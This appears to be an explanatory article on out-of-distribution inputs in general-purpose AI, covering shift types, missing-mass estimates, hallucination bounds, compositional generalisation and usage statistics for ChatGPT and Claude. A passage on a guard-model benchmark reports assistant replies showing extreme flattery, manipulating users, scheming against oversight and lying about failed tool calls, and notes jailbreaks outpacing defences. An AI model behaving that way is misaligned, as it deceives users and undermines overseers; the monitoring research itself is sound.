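# Out-of-distribution inputs in general-purpose AI: how breadth of use affects robustness

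## What "out of distribution" means for a general-purpose model

People use machine-learning models on inputs that nobody picked in advance. Researchers call an input *out of distribution* (OOD) when it is absent from, or very unlikely under, a stated body of reference data, usually the data the model learned from. Accuracy may drop on such inputs, and an assistant that behaves safely on familiar requests may not do so on unfamiliar ones. *Robustness* usually means how well a model maintains its performance and safe behaviour when the inputs change.

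The term "out of distribution" is easy to apply to a narrow model. If a program sorts scanned invoices by supplier, its developers can list every image it learned from, and a photograph of a cat is not on the list. The term is harder to apply to an assistant built on a large language model, which first learned to predict text from much of the public web. That text almost certainly includes invoices and descriptions of cats, and there is no obvious way to decide whether a given request is "in" data that broad.

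Assistants of this breadth fall under the term *general-purpose AI*, which the EU's AI Act defines in law. Under *Article 3* (European Commission), a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into a variety of downstream products. A general-purpose AI *system* is a product that is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. The July 2026 amendments (Council of the EU, 2026) leave these definitions unchanged, since their only changes to Article 3 are to reword "safety component" and add two categories of company size.

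The Act's definition sets no minimum number of tasks and no rule for telling one task from another. The Act also defines an "intended purpose", which includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider has in mind. The invoice sorter's intended purpose would give a fair idea of which inputs to expect, much more so than "a variety of purposes" does.

### Two kinds of shift

A *distribution* is the relative frequency with which different inputs occur in some source. If seven in ten training invoices come from domestic suppliers and one in a thousand is handwritten, those proportions are part of the training distribution. The *deployment distribution* is the mix of inputs the model receives after release, and its proportions can differ from those in training.

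*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) treats the data as a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and their labels Y. Under *covariate shift*, P(X) changes but the set of labels stays the same. For example, the invoices might start to arrive as phone photographs instead of flat scans, but from the same suppliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a move from handwritten to typed characters. Under *semantic shift*, new kinds of thing appear, so P(Y) changes and P(X) changes with it. For example, users of a food classifier might upload selfies, or a model whose only labels are cat and dog might receive a picture of an airplane, which neither label fits.

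The distinction matters because developers usually want opposite behaviour in the two cases. The invoice sorter should still work on invoices photographed with a phone, but it should decline to name a supplier when given a picture of a cat. The 2021 survey by Yang and colleagues lists some exceptions, such as medical imaging and privacy-sensitive work, where a developer may want the model to reject any input that departs from its training data, including covariate shift.

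Neither definition applies to an assistant without modification. Every possible answer is a string of text, so the set of "labels" never formally grows. The nearest thing to a new class is a new *task type*, meaning a group of requests that somebody has decided to treat as the same kind of task. P(X, Y) doesn't determine how requests should be grouped. A Faroese tax letter is a covariate shift if the class is "translation", but it may be the first member of a new class if "translation of Faroese legal documents" is treated as a separate task type.

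Distribution shift can also leave the input looking entirely normal. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes *concept shift*, a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, p(y|x). The survey introduces distribution shift by asking which team Messi plays for. A model whose training ended before 2023 may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. This example seems to fit concept shift best, because people asked the question in the same words before and after the transfer and only the correct answer changed. A search for unusual inputs would therefore miss the shift.

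### Why one P and one Q are not enough

The classical set-up compares a single training distribution with a possibly different test distribution. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "too coarse" for foundation models, the large models on which developers build many applications.

A general-purpose model has no single training distribution P. Pretraining uses a very large and varied dataset. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and behave safely, using a much smaller dataset that looks quite different. The idea that a shift can occur between different pairs of datasets predates current assistants. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language systems on new data, gives each shift a "locus", which can be between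 training and test data, between pretraining and fine-tuning data, between pretraining and test data, or between all of them.

Wang and colleagues call a reference distribution P fully observable when a representative sample of it is available, partially observable when only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset is available, and unobservable when there is no sample. Pretraining data often fall into the last two categories, especially for proprietary models. In those cases, outside researchers have no representative sample of the training data to compare a request with.

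Q, the distribution of inputs in deployment, is also hard to specify. Wang and colleagues call a deployment *open-ended* when nobody can list or bound the possible shifts at design time. Several shifts can also occur at once, as when a clinician asks about a new drug in a patient group that the training data barely cover, and wants the answer in an unusual form. By definition, no method with a fixed list of covered cases can cover an open-ended deployment completely, but this doesn't tell us how much the method misses. A deployment could be open-ended whether the training set missed one real request in ten or one in a million.

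Broad pretraining, by contrast, makes fewer requests unfamiliar. A request that a narrow system could not have handled may closely resemble thousands of examples on the web. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions (2026)*, a paper on confining a model to chosen subjects, describes the boundary between in- and out-of-distribution as blurry for models trained on web-scale data. The definitions alone cannot show whether broad training data reduces the number of unfamiliar requests more than broad use increases it.

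### The stage-aware definition

Wang and colleagues replace the single P with one distribution per training stage, $D^{(k)}$. An input $x$ is OOD with respect to stage $k$ if it is unlikely under $D^{(k)}$ in some specified sense, for instance if its probability falls below a threshold:

$$p_{D^{(k)}}(x) < \tau_k$$

An alternative test is whether $x$ lies outside an estimate of the region that the stage's data occupy. The input is OOD for the model if it is OOD for at least one stage that is "operationally relevant to the task".

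Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format. Suppose a user pastes in an old maintenance form with numbered fields. Field 4 contains a short routine in COBOL, a programming language from around 1960, and field 7 reads "target: Python", but nothing on the form is phrased as a request.

Pretraining probably covered every part of the input. The web has plenty of COBOL, far more Python, and many forms, so by most measures the input is familiar at this stage.

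Wang and colleagues divide post-training into two parts. In the first, *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns from pairs of instructions and good responses. If nearly all of those instructions are plain sentences, the form is unfamiliar at this stage, and the model might describe the form or fill in field 8 when the user wanted a translation, even though it has the knowledge to translate the routine. In the second part, the model learns from data such as people's preferences between answers. Raters may well have rewarded warnings about destructive code in ordinary chats, but if the COBOL routine deletes customer records, it is unclear whether the model would show the same caution when the request comes as a numbered form.

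The model may go through one more stage of training. If a bank has fine-tuned it on thousands of its own maintenance forms, this form could be a typical input for the bank's copy.

Distinguishing these gaps is useful because they need different fixes. More COBOL in the training data would do little to help the user with the form, but rewording the request as "translate this routine into Python" might fix the problem immediately. Wang and colleagues also argue that some gaps should be addressed with outside tools rather than by changing the model.

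The definition is weak because it does not say how to decide which data is "operationally relevant". For example, it is unclear whether the original instruction data still counts once the bank has fine-tuned its copy. In practice, people may have to see the model fail first and then work out which training stage had too little similar data. If so, the label "OOD" explains less about the failure than it seems to.

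### Naming the reference and the measure

Calling a request OOD therefore has a definite meaning only when the speaker specifies the reference distribution, the measure of similarity, and the threshold at which an input counts as unlikely. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal make a related criticism of the standard definition, which requires only a difference in distribution. They distinguish four types of OOD data (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions). They worry that researchers will believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

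Whether an input counts as out of distribution can depend on the measure used. Nearly every long message is new when judged by exact match, because nobody has typed that precise string before, but almost none is new when judged by broad topic. Raw probability falls as a text gets longer, because a language model multiplies together the probabilities of the text's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a typical token has a probability of one quarter, a ten-token question scores about $10^{-6}$ and a hundred-token question about $10^{-60}$. A single fixed threshold would therefore flag long questions, even ordinary ones. Methods that score unfamiliarity have to correct for effects like this.

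Because the real reference data are often unavailable, some researchers build a reference they can control. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), a study of where language models stop generalising, uses a small model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 generated and that should contain no typos. The study then adds one typo to each of a varying share of words. The model reads single characters, so a typo cannot also change how the text is split into tokens. Typos are more or less OOD by design here, and the size of the shift is known. The drawback is that the model is tiny and unlike a commercial assistant, which has seen millions of typos.

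*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to real systems. It studies *guard models*, separate classifiers that label a conversation safe or unsafe. Commercial guard models have trained on vast safety datasets, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. The team therefore trains its own guards from an ordinary pretrained model, using 85,164 labelled conversations and 533,620 general examples of instruction following. They deliberately leave several known kinds of failure out of the training data, such as lying about a failed software call, and test the guards on those. An automated judge checked samples of the training conversations for the excluded failures. It usually flagged under 1% of them, and most of those flags were mistakes.

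The excluded failures are OOD only relative to that post-training set. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining may well have included similar material, but they argue that this matters little because a guard model learns which behaviour is acceptable from post-training. That is a substantive assumption, and anyone who rejects it will consider the test sets less unfamiliar than the label "OOD" suggests.

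### New, rare, difficult, adversarial, harmful

People often conflate five properties when they discuss OOD inputs. A request is new if the reference data contain nothing like it, and rare if they contain little like it. It is difficult if the model is likely to get it wrong. It is adversarial if someone designed it to make the model fail, and harmful if a helpful answer would do damage. Each request below has one of these properties but lacks another.

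| Request | It is | It is not |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of two arbitrary five-digit numbers | New, by exact match | Difficult |
| A grammar question about a language with a few hundred web pages | Rare | New |
| Tomorrow's closing price of a famous share | Difficult | Rare |
| A jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training) copied from an old forum post that developers have since trained against | Adversarial | New |
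| A plainly worded order for a phishing email | Harmful | Adversarial |

Rare inputs are easily mistaken for new ones in practice. Li and colleagues point out that an outlier may come from a sparse part of the training distribution, in which case no shift has occurred. They also distinguish novelty from uncertainty. A model can be unsure about a familiar input because it is ambiguous, while a model trained only on cars and trucks may label a dog a truck with full confidence. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that safety monitors should be judged on whether they catch wrong predictions, because good results at spotting OOD inputs "can give a false impression of safety".

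Wang and colleagues do not separate difficulty from novelty. They count a request for twenty-digit multiplication as OOD, along with a question about yesterday's news. But multiplication problems are common in text, and under their definition the multiplication request is OOD only if the chosen measure is sensitive to the number of digits. It seems clearer to call the request difficult and leave open whether it is also new.

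Adversarial inputs are only sometimes out of distribution. The 2021 survey by Yang and colleagues classifies adversarial examples as covariate shift, which fits a new attack. But developers keep training on known jailbreaks, so an attack that was OOD for last year's model may be in distribution for this year's. According to Feng and colleagues, defences against one jailbreak often fail against the next, which gives attackers a reason to keep looking for new ones.

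Their benchmark separates novelty from harm. It includes 500 harmless conversations in machine-translated Swahili, which are new relative to the restricted training set, and 784 unsafe conversations from the same distribution as the training data. In three of the seven failure sets, the user's prompts are ordinary, but the assistant's replies show extreme flattery, attempts to control the user, or scheming against oversight. Checking only the user's messages would give no reason to flag these conversations.

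## How wider use produces more unseen inputs

A model that serves more people for more purposes receives more varied requests, and some of these will be unlike anything in the reference data. Such unfamiliar requests can accumulate quickly, but they raise the failure rate only if the model is more likely to get them wrong than familiar ones.

### Combinations

Suppose requests vary by task, language and answer format, and each of these can take five values. There are then 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 kinds of request, and a developer could test every one. Now suppose requests vary in eight respects, with twenty values each. That gives 20⁸, or 25.6 billion, combinations. A service that received a million requests a day, each a different combination, would take about 70 years to receive them all. A test set of 10,000 prompts could cover at most one in every 2.56 million combinations.

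Eight is not a high number of ways for an assistant's inputs to vary. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists intents, languages, users' expertise, conversation histories, document types, retrieval conditions and "other relevant circumstances". *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) raised the concern before current assistants existed, and argued that open-ended inputs leave room for unexpected capabilities to go undetected.

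Most of the 25.6 billion combinations will never occur, because hardly anyone would ask for them. Others may differ in ways that don't affect the model, so the count alone proves little. Robustness depends on how often unseen combinations occur and how often the model fails on them.

### The long tail

In many collections, a few items are very common and many are rare. Under Zipf's law, the best-known description of this pattern, the item ranked *r* by frequency occurs roughly 1/*r* times as often as the most common item. In English text, for example, the most common word appears about twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third.

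Suppose a service's requests fall into a million task types and follow this law exactly. The most common type makes up about 7% of requests, and the top thousand make up 52%. The other 999,000 types make up the remaining 48%, although none accounts for more than about one request in 14,400. Task types that are individually rare but together make up a substantial share of use are called the *long tail*. If there were only 100,000 types, the top thousand would make up 62% of requests. Adding types therefore reduces the share of requests that go to the common ones, even if each new type is rare.

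Heaps' law describes how the number of distinct items grows with the size of the sample. A text of *n* words contains roughly

$$V(n) = K n^{\beta}$$

different words, where for English *K* is typically between 10 and 100 and β between 0.4 and 0.6. With *K* = 50 and β = 0.5, a million words of text contain 50,000 different words and a hundred million contain 500,000. The vocabulary keeps growing, but more and more slowly. After a million words, the chance that the next word is new is about 1 in 40. After a hundred million, it is about 1 in 400.

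More traffic raises the share of unseen inputs only if the mix of inputs changes, for example because the product launches in another country or gains access to people's files. If the same kinds of people keep asking for the same kinds of things, new types of input keep arriving, but they make up a shrinking share of arrivals when the developer compares them with a growing log of past inputs. If the developer compares them with a fixed test set instead, the share stays the same and only the absolute number rises.

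Both laws come from the study of words. Task types may follow them only loosely, and the fit will depend partly on how one defines the types.

### Missing mass

The *missing mass* is the probability that the next input belongs to a type that has not yet appeared in the sample. Nobody can observe it directly, but Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate it while working on German ciphers in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is

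$$\hat{M} = \frac{N_1}{N}$$

where $N$ is the size of the sample and $N_1$ is the number of types that occur in it exactly once. If a log of a million prompts contains 300,000 such singletons, there is about a 30% chance that the next prompt will be of a new type.

Removing each prompt from the log in turn and checking whether its type still appears among the others shows why the estimate works. The type is missing only if it was a singleton, so the removed prompt counts as new in exactly $N_1$ of the $n$ cases. The estimate also fits with Heaps' law, under which the chance that the next item is new equals $\beta V/n$. Setting this equal to $N_1/n$ gives $N_1 = \beta V$, so with β = 0.5 about half of the $V$ types seen so far should be singletons.

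The estimate depends heavily on how narrowly the types are defined. If 900,000 of the same million prompts have wording that occurs only once, the next prompt has an estimated 90% chance of having new wording. Classifying the prompts by task, language and format might give the 300,000 singletons and the 30% estimate above. With 25 broad topics, each topic would probably appear thousands of times, so the estimate would be zero. All three estimates are correct for their own classifications.

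When input types are defined more finely, more inputs count as new, but a new input is less likely to cause an error. A good model will rarely fail on a familiar question in new words, but it might fail on a request about a topic that appears nowhere in a million prompts. The missing mass, which is the probability that the next input belongs to an unseen type, therefore can't be read as a failure rate.

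The estimate also holds only if the next prompt comes from the same distribution as the log, and broader use changes that distribution. Suppose a fifth of next month's prompts come from a new group of users, and 80% of that group's prompts are of types missing from the log. The chance that a prompt is of a new type then rises from 30% to 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40%, an increase that could not be predicted from the old log. A type missing from the log may still be common in the pretraining data, which is a different reference distribution.

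### Facts seen once

If the sample is a model's training data and the types are facts, the same estimate gives a lower bound on errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with birthdays in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, they expect a base model (one that has only been pretrained) to give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts.

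Their theorem covers *arbitrary facts*. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question, so no pattern connects them. The *singleton rate*, $s$, is the number of questions that appear exactly once in the training data with a real answer, divided by the number of training examples $N$. With probability at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

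$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $W$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. For birthdays it is 364. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model assigns to its more likely responses with the probability of those same responses in the training distribution.

The correction terms are sometimes large. With a singleton rate of 20% and a billion training examples, the bound is about 18.9% minus δ. With a million examples, it is only about 7.7% minus δ, because the third term subtracts nearly 12 percentage points.

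The bound follows from Good–Turing, which uses the singletons to estimate what share of questions concern facts missing from the training data. If the model answers those questions, it has to guess, and a guessed birthday is wrong 364 times in 365. The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but if it did so more often than its training text does, it would be miscalibrated and δ would be large.

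The bound assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that test questions come from the same distribution as training questions. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors in practice, where these conditions fail. The bound also assumes that the model is calibrated, and a model that isn't can avoid these errors altogether. For example, a system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The bound therefore applies to base models, and post-training may move a model away from calibration.

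The theorem concerns the tail of the training distribution, not distribution shift. Kalai and colleagues list out-of-distribution prompts as a separate source of error. Their example is the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare in the training data and may lead some models to a wrong answer.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested an earlier form of the bound, from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Using 10,000 facts about films, they trained simple models that predict each item from the one before it. As the share of facts that appeared once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed well below that share, which the bound allows because miscalibration rose too.

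They then deliberately miscalibrated a small language model, T5-Small, by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of fine-tuning, which cut hallucination by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucination, and only repetition at the start of training reduced it, by 8–10%.

More training data will not necessarily solve the problem. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that a larger dataset alone cannot eliminate hallucination once a model gives some probability to statements outside its training data. Their proof relies on the original framework's strong assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

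Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that this assumption leaves almost no room for discovery, whereas in science some untested statements are much more plausible than others. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and DNA edits, and found that training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more correct proposals that the models could not have seen in training. A large missing mass is therefore not purely bad if the model can tell likely truths from unlikely ones.

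A model is more likely to handle a new request correctly if the right response follows from something it has already learned. It can know that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen that pair of numbers, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) makes the same distinction between one-off details, which produce unavoidable errors, and recurring regularities such as grammar, which do not.

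### Generalising across the parts

The 25.6 billion combinations are alarming only if the model has to learn each one separately. If it can learn the twenty values of each of the eight conditions and then combine them, it has 160 values to learn.

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues formalize this in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025). They consider tasks with $T$ steps and $D$ possible operations at each step, which gives $D^T$ tasks. They prove that a suitable learner trained on $D \ln(100DT)$ randomly drawn tasks can identify new tasks from the whole family with at most a 2% chance of error. If the eight conditions behaved like eight steps with twenty operations each, 194 training tasks would be enough for all 25.6 billion, because that many random draws will almost certainly include every operation at every step at least once.

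The theorem covers an ideal learner with unlimited examples of each training task, but Abedsoltan and colleagues found similar behaviour in a real transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. Each of their tasks had a secret set of positions in a string of ones and zeros, and the model had to work out from examples whether the digits at those positions added up to an odd number. With strings of 15 digits and seven secret positions, a model that trained on 122 tasks and wrote out its intermediate steps was more than 95% accurate on about 6,400 unseen tasks. Without those steps, it did only slightly better than chance, however many tasks it trained on.

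In a smaller version with ten digits and three secret positions, listed in a fixed order, the team removed some tasks from training. When they removed every task that used both position 4 and position 6, the model still scored 96.2% on those tasks, so it could handle a new pairing of familiar positions. When they removed every task with position 5 in second place, it scored 45.6% on those tasks, about chance, even though it had seen position 5 elsewhere in the order.

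This is good evidence that a huge number of combinations need not lead to many failures. It is weaker evidence about assistants, because the proof assumes tasks are drawn evenly from the whole family, whereas real requests probably include many rare parts as well as many rare combinations. If a language appears in one request in 100,000, 194 random examples will almost certainly not include it.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, on problems that combine two operations. With no combined examples in fine-tuning, the model solved none of the problems, even with 64 attempts at each. With 250 combined examples, it solved 33.6% overall, but 69% when the outer operation was "canvas" and 0% when it was "crop". Some training on combined problems seems to be necessary, and it helps more with some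 operations than others.

Image models have shown a similar weakness. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), accuracy fell by 27–95% on unseen combinations of familiar concepts. More data of the same kind did not fix this, but training on more varied combinations helped. If the result carries over to language models, the variety of broad training data matters more than its quantity.

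Recombination also cannot supply facts newer than the training data. Wang and colleagues warn that when several kinds of shift occur together, methods designed for one kind lose more performance than the sum of the losses from each shift alone.

### Shares and errors

The overall failure rate combines how often each task type occurs with how often the model fails on it. If task type $k$ has share $p_k$ of all requests and error rate $e_k$, then

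$$F = \sum_k p_k e_k$$

Software engineers have long used such sums and call the set of shares an *operational profile*. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) gives the continuous version, an integral that weights each input that causes an error by the probability that it comes next.

Suppose a model fails on 2% of common tasks and 20% of rare ones. If 95% of requests are common, its overall failure rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%. If use then broadens until 30% of requests are rare, the rate becomes 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 20% = 7.4%. The same model now fails about two and a half times as often. If broader training then cuts the failure rate on rare tasks to 5%, the overall rate falls back to 2.9%.

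| Mix of requests | 20% error on rare tasks | 5% error on rare tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 95% common, 5% rare | 2.9% | 2.15% |
| 70% common, 30% rare | 7.4% | 2.9% |

Broader training reduced failures here, but broader use increased them. If use had stayed narrow, the better model would have failed only 2.15% of the time.

Real test scores can differ by more than the rates in this example. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. By a weighted average, someone who drew nine-tenths of their questions from the first set would see about 87% accuracy, and someone with the opposite mix would see about 59%. These mixes and the evaluation's own are illustrative and don't come from records of what users asked.

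The formula is exact, but it is usually applied to inexact numbers. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) groups requests so that those within a group are comparable in difficulty. "Rare tasks" would be too broad a group, since it could include both easy limericks and hard legal translations. Its error rate could then rise from 20% to 30% without any change in the 70/30 split, because more of the rare requests were legal translations. The paper also treats each group's share of requests as uncertain, because a short usage log provides little evidence about groups that barely appear in it.

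### When breadth hurts, and when it doesn't

With only two groups, the formula simplifies to

$$F = e_{\text{common}} + r\,(e_{\text{rare}} - e_{\text{common}})$$

where $r$ is the share of rare requests. The failure rate depends on that share multiplied by the *excess* error, the amount by which the model does worse on rare tasks than on common ones. In the example, the share rose sixfold, from 5% to 30%, and broader training cut the excess sixfold, from 18 percentage points to 3. The two changes cancelled exactly.

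Broader use raises the overall error rate when the share of rare requests grows faster than the extra error on them shrinks. This is most likely when the new requests depend on arbitrary facts, parts missing from the training data, or combinations the model can't assemble. The overall rate can also rise if broader training makes the model worse at common tasks. If the error rate on those tasks rose from 2% to 3%, the overall rate would be 3.6% instead of 2.9%.

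If a model handles rare tasks as well as common ones, broader use does not change its failure rate, whatever the mix of tasks and even if every request is a combination it has never seen. The total number of failures would still grow with traffic.

Broadening training and use together lowers the overall error rate when the extra error on rare tasks falls by a larger factor than their share of use rises. If training brought the error on rare tasks down to 3%, the overall rate under the broader mix would be 2.3%, lower than the original rate. Broader use can lower the overall rate even without further training if new users ask for easier things. A model that mostly writes difficult software will fail less often on average once people also start asking it for recipes.

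The average failure rate can stay the same while the rate for particular users changes. In the example, the overall rate was 2.9% at both the start and the end, but rare tasks went from causing about a third of all failures to just over half. By the end, someone with only rare tasks would see the model fail 5% of the time, down from 20% but still two and a half times the rate for someone with only common tasks.

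## What people actually ask large models to do

To apply the failure-rate formula to a real service, a developer needs to know what share of requests belongs to each task type. AI companies hold nearly all the records needed to calculate these shares, and outsiders mostly see summary statistics. Those statistics depend on whose conversations a study sampled and how a classifier sorted them.

### The main measurements

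*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) tracks use of OpenAI's chatbot from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the study sampled 1.5 million conversations and that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users.

Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how people use Claude on Claude.ai, the consumer website, and through the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) used data from November 2025, and Anthropic (2026) repeated the analysis with data from February.

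*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models from different companies. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) studied Claude.ai conversations using data from Anthropic.

| Study | Sample | Dates | Method of classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations | November 2022 to July 2025 | A model assigns one of 24 topics, and labels the user as asking, doing or expressing |
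| Appel and colleagues | Claude.ai conversations and API records | November 2025 | A model matches each record to a work task from an occupational database |
| Anthropic | 1 million conversations from Claude.ai and the API | 5 to 12 February 2026 | The same |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Metadata on 100 trillion tokens, with topics for about 0.25% of prompts | Mainly November 2024 to November 2025 | A Google classifier labels the first 1,000 characters |
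| Shao and colleagues | 249,834 Claude.ai conversations | 25 April to 9 May 2026 | A model scores 17 attributes of each conversation |

On ChatGPT, practical guidance, information seeking and writing make up about four in five messages, as Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, summarise the results. Adults under 26 send nearly half of all messages, according to the Fuqua School of Business' *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*

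Claude's users ask for more technical work. Computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026. These tasks had already reached 46% on the API in November 2025.

Programming takes an even larger share on OpenRouter, where Aubakirova and colleagues report that it rose from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year. The starting figure is less certain because consistent topic labels only began in May. Programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones, so half of the tokens would correspond to only a fifth to a quarter of the requests. Most of the study's topic analyses leave out prompts that fit no category, which are probably the most unusual ones.

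Shao and colleagues looked at the stakes of each conversation. About a third contained no task to assess. Of the rest, 56% were consequential or high-stakes, for instance because a mistake would affect other people or be hard to undo. In legal and financial guidance, about 24% of conversations were high-stakes.

They also found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations. This figure doesn't measure how often inputs were unfamiliar, because in 42.0% of the cases with friction, the user gave too little detail and the model misread the request, which can easily happen with a very common task. Limits on the model's abilities accounted for 28.5% of these cases.

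### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic produced the data for the Stanford study with *Clio*, a system that it described in *Clio* (2024). Clio uses AI models to summarise millions of conversations so that no employee has to read them. It works in several steps:

1. A model extracts *facets* from each conversation, such as the user's request, the language and the number of turns. Its instructions tell it to leave out personal details.
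2. Clio groups conversations with similar facets into clusters, and a model describes each cluster.
3. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example.
4. Another model grades each description from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.
5. Clio arranges the remaining clusters into broader groups.

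The third step protects privacy by discarding rare requests, which matter most for estimating novelty. If 40 people asked for help with a new kind of customs form, their cluster could fall below the threshold and be discarded. The Good–Turing estimate needs a count of types that occur exactly once, and the published clusters contain none, so outsiders can't use them to make the estimate. Anthropic could make it from its own logs before filtering.

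The Stanford data are also coarse because they divide user requests into only 185 clusters, which average about 1,350 conversations each. Anthropic removed the conversations that broke its usage policies (fewer than 5% of the total), so the data contain little information about harmful requests.

The labels deserve some caution. For each facet, the team compared a model's labels with their own on ten conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. The model's initial accuracy was 56%, and the team revised its instructions until accuracy reached 100% on the same ten conversations. That result is weak evidence of accuracy on a quarter of a million others.

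### Concentration and spread

The Economic Index uses O\*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks. Appel and colleagues found more than 3,000 distinct O\*NET tasks on Claude.ai. The ten most common made up the following shares of use:

| | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 21% | 23% | 24% | 19% |
| API | – | 28% | 32% | 33% |

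The most common task in November was "modifying software to correct errors", which made up 6% of Claude.ai conversations and about 10% of API records. Use of Claude.ai was less concentrated in the top tasks than Zipf's law predicts. If 3,000 tasks followed the law exactly, the first would account for about 12% of conversations and the top ten for about 34%. The tasks outside the top ten shared 76% of conversations, an average of roughly one in 3,900 each.

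Anthropic attributes part of the fall from 24% to 19% to coding work that moved from Claude.ai to the API, so the fall is weaker evidence that use is spreading than it looks. Personal use also grew, from 35% of conversations to 42%, and coursework's share dropped from 19% to 12%. Some students were on winter break during the February sample, and a wave of new sign-ups had brought in more casual users.

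Yet almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in an earlier sample, and it contained far fewer new tasks than the November sample. People were dividing their requests more evenly among tasks that Anthropic had already seen. In the failure-rate formula, the shares $p_k$ changed a good deal, but the list of task types hardly grew. A developer with the November list could have kept the same tests and adjusted their weights.

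Task concentration in API use rose mostly between August and November, then stayed roughly flat even though coding continued to grow. This is partly because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into many smaller API calls, which the classifier labels as distinct tasks. If a programmer asks for one repair, the classifier may record a search, an edit and a test. Some of the apparent variety comes from this splitting and would be there even if every programmer wanted the same thing.

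### What occupational categories can and cannot show

O\*NET categories are useful for tracking known kinds of work over time. For example, Anthropic estimates that about 49% of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks performed with Claude, a figure that barely changed between November and February. This is reasonable evidence that Claude's reach across occupations had stopped growing quickly, at least for tasks common enough to appear in a sample.

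The categories are much less informative about novelty, because a classifier that must choose from a list written in advance cannot identify a task missing from it. The category "modifying software to correct errors" would also include both a missing bracket in a student's homework and a timing fault in a pacemaker's control software. A model's training data could contain thousands of examples like the first and none like the second.

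Requests that have nothing to do with a job are also classified as job tasks, so a question about last night's football score counts as part of someone's paid work. The average US wage attached to Claude.ai tasks fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour between the two samples. Anthropic attributes this mainly to more simple factual questions, such as sports results and the weather, and to less coding.

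Researchers can check how much a fixed list of topics misses by sorting the same conversations a second way. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) did this with 202,590 conversations in *How People Use ChatGPT*, which shares its main title with OpenAI's study. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which ran from December 2022 to February 2026. They first sorted the conversations into OpenAI's 24 topics, then used software to find clusters separately in each country.

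OpenAI's "Practical Guidance" topic does not distinguish a question about symptoms from one about religious practice. The clusters did separate such uses:

- Translation between Urdu and English was the largest cluster in Pakistan, with 7.2% of conversations.
- Health and wellness was the largest in India (8.0%) and Brazil (9.2%).
- Current affairs was the second largest in Nigeria (7.0%).
- Self-reflection and emotional conversations reached 5.5% in Brazil, but did not make the top 15 clusters elsewhere.

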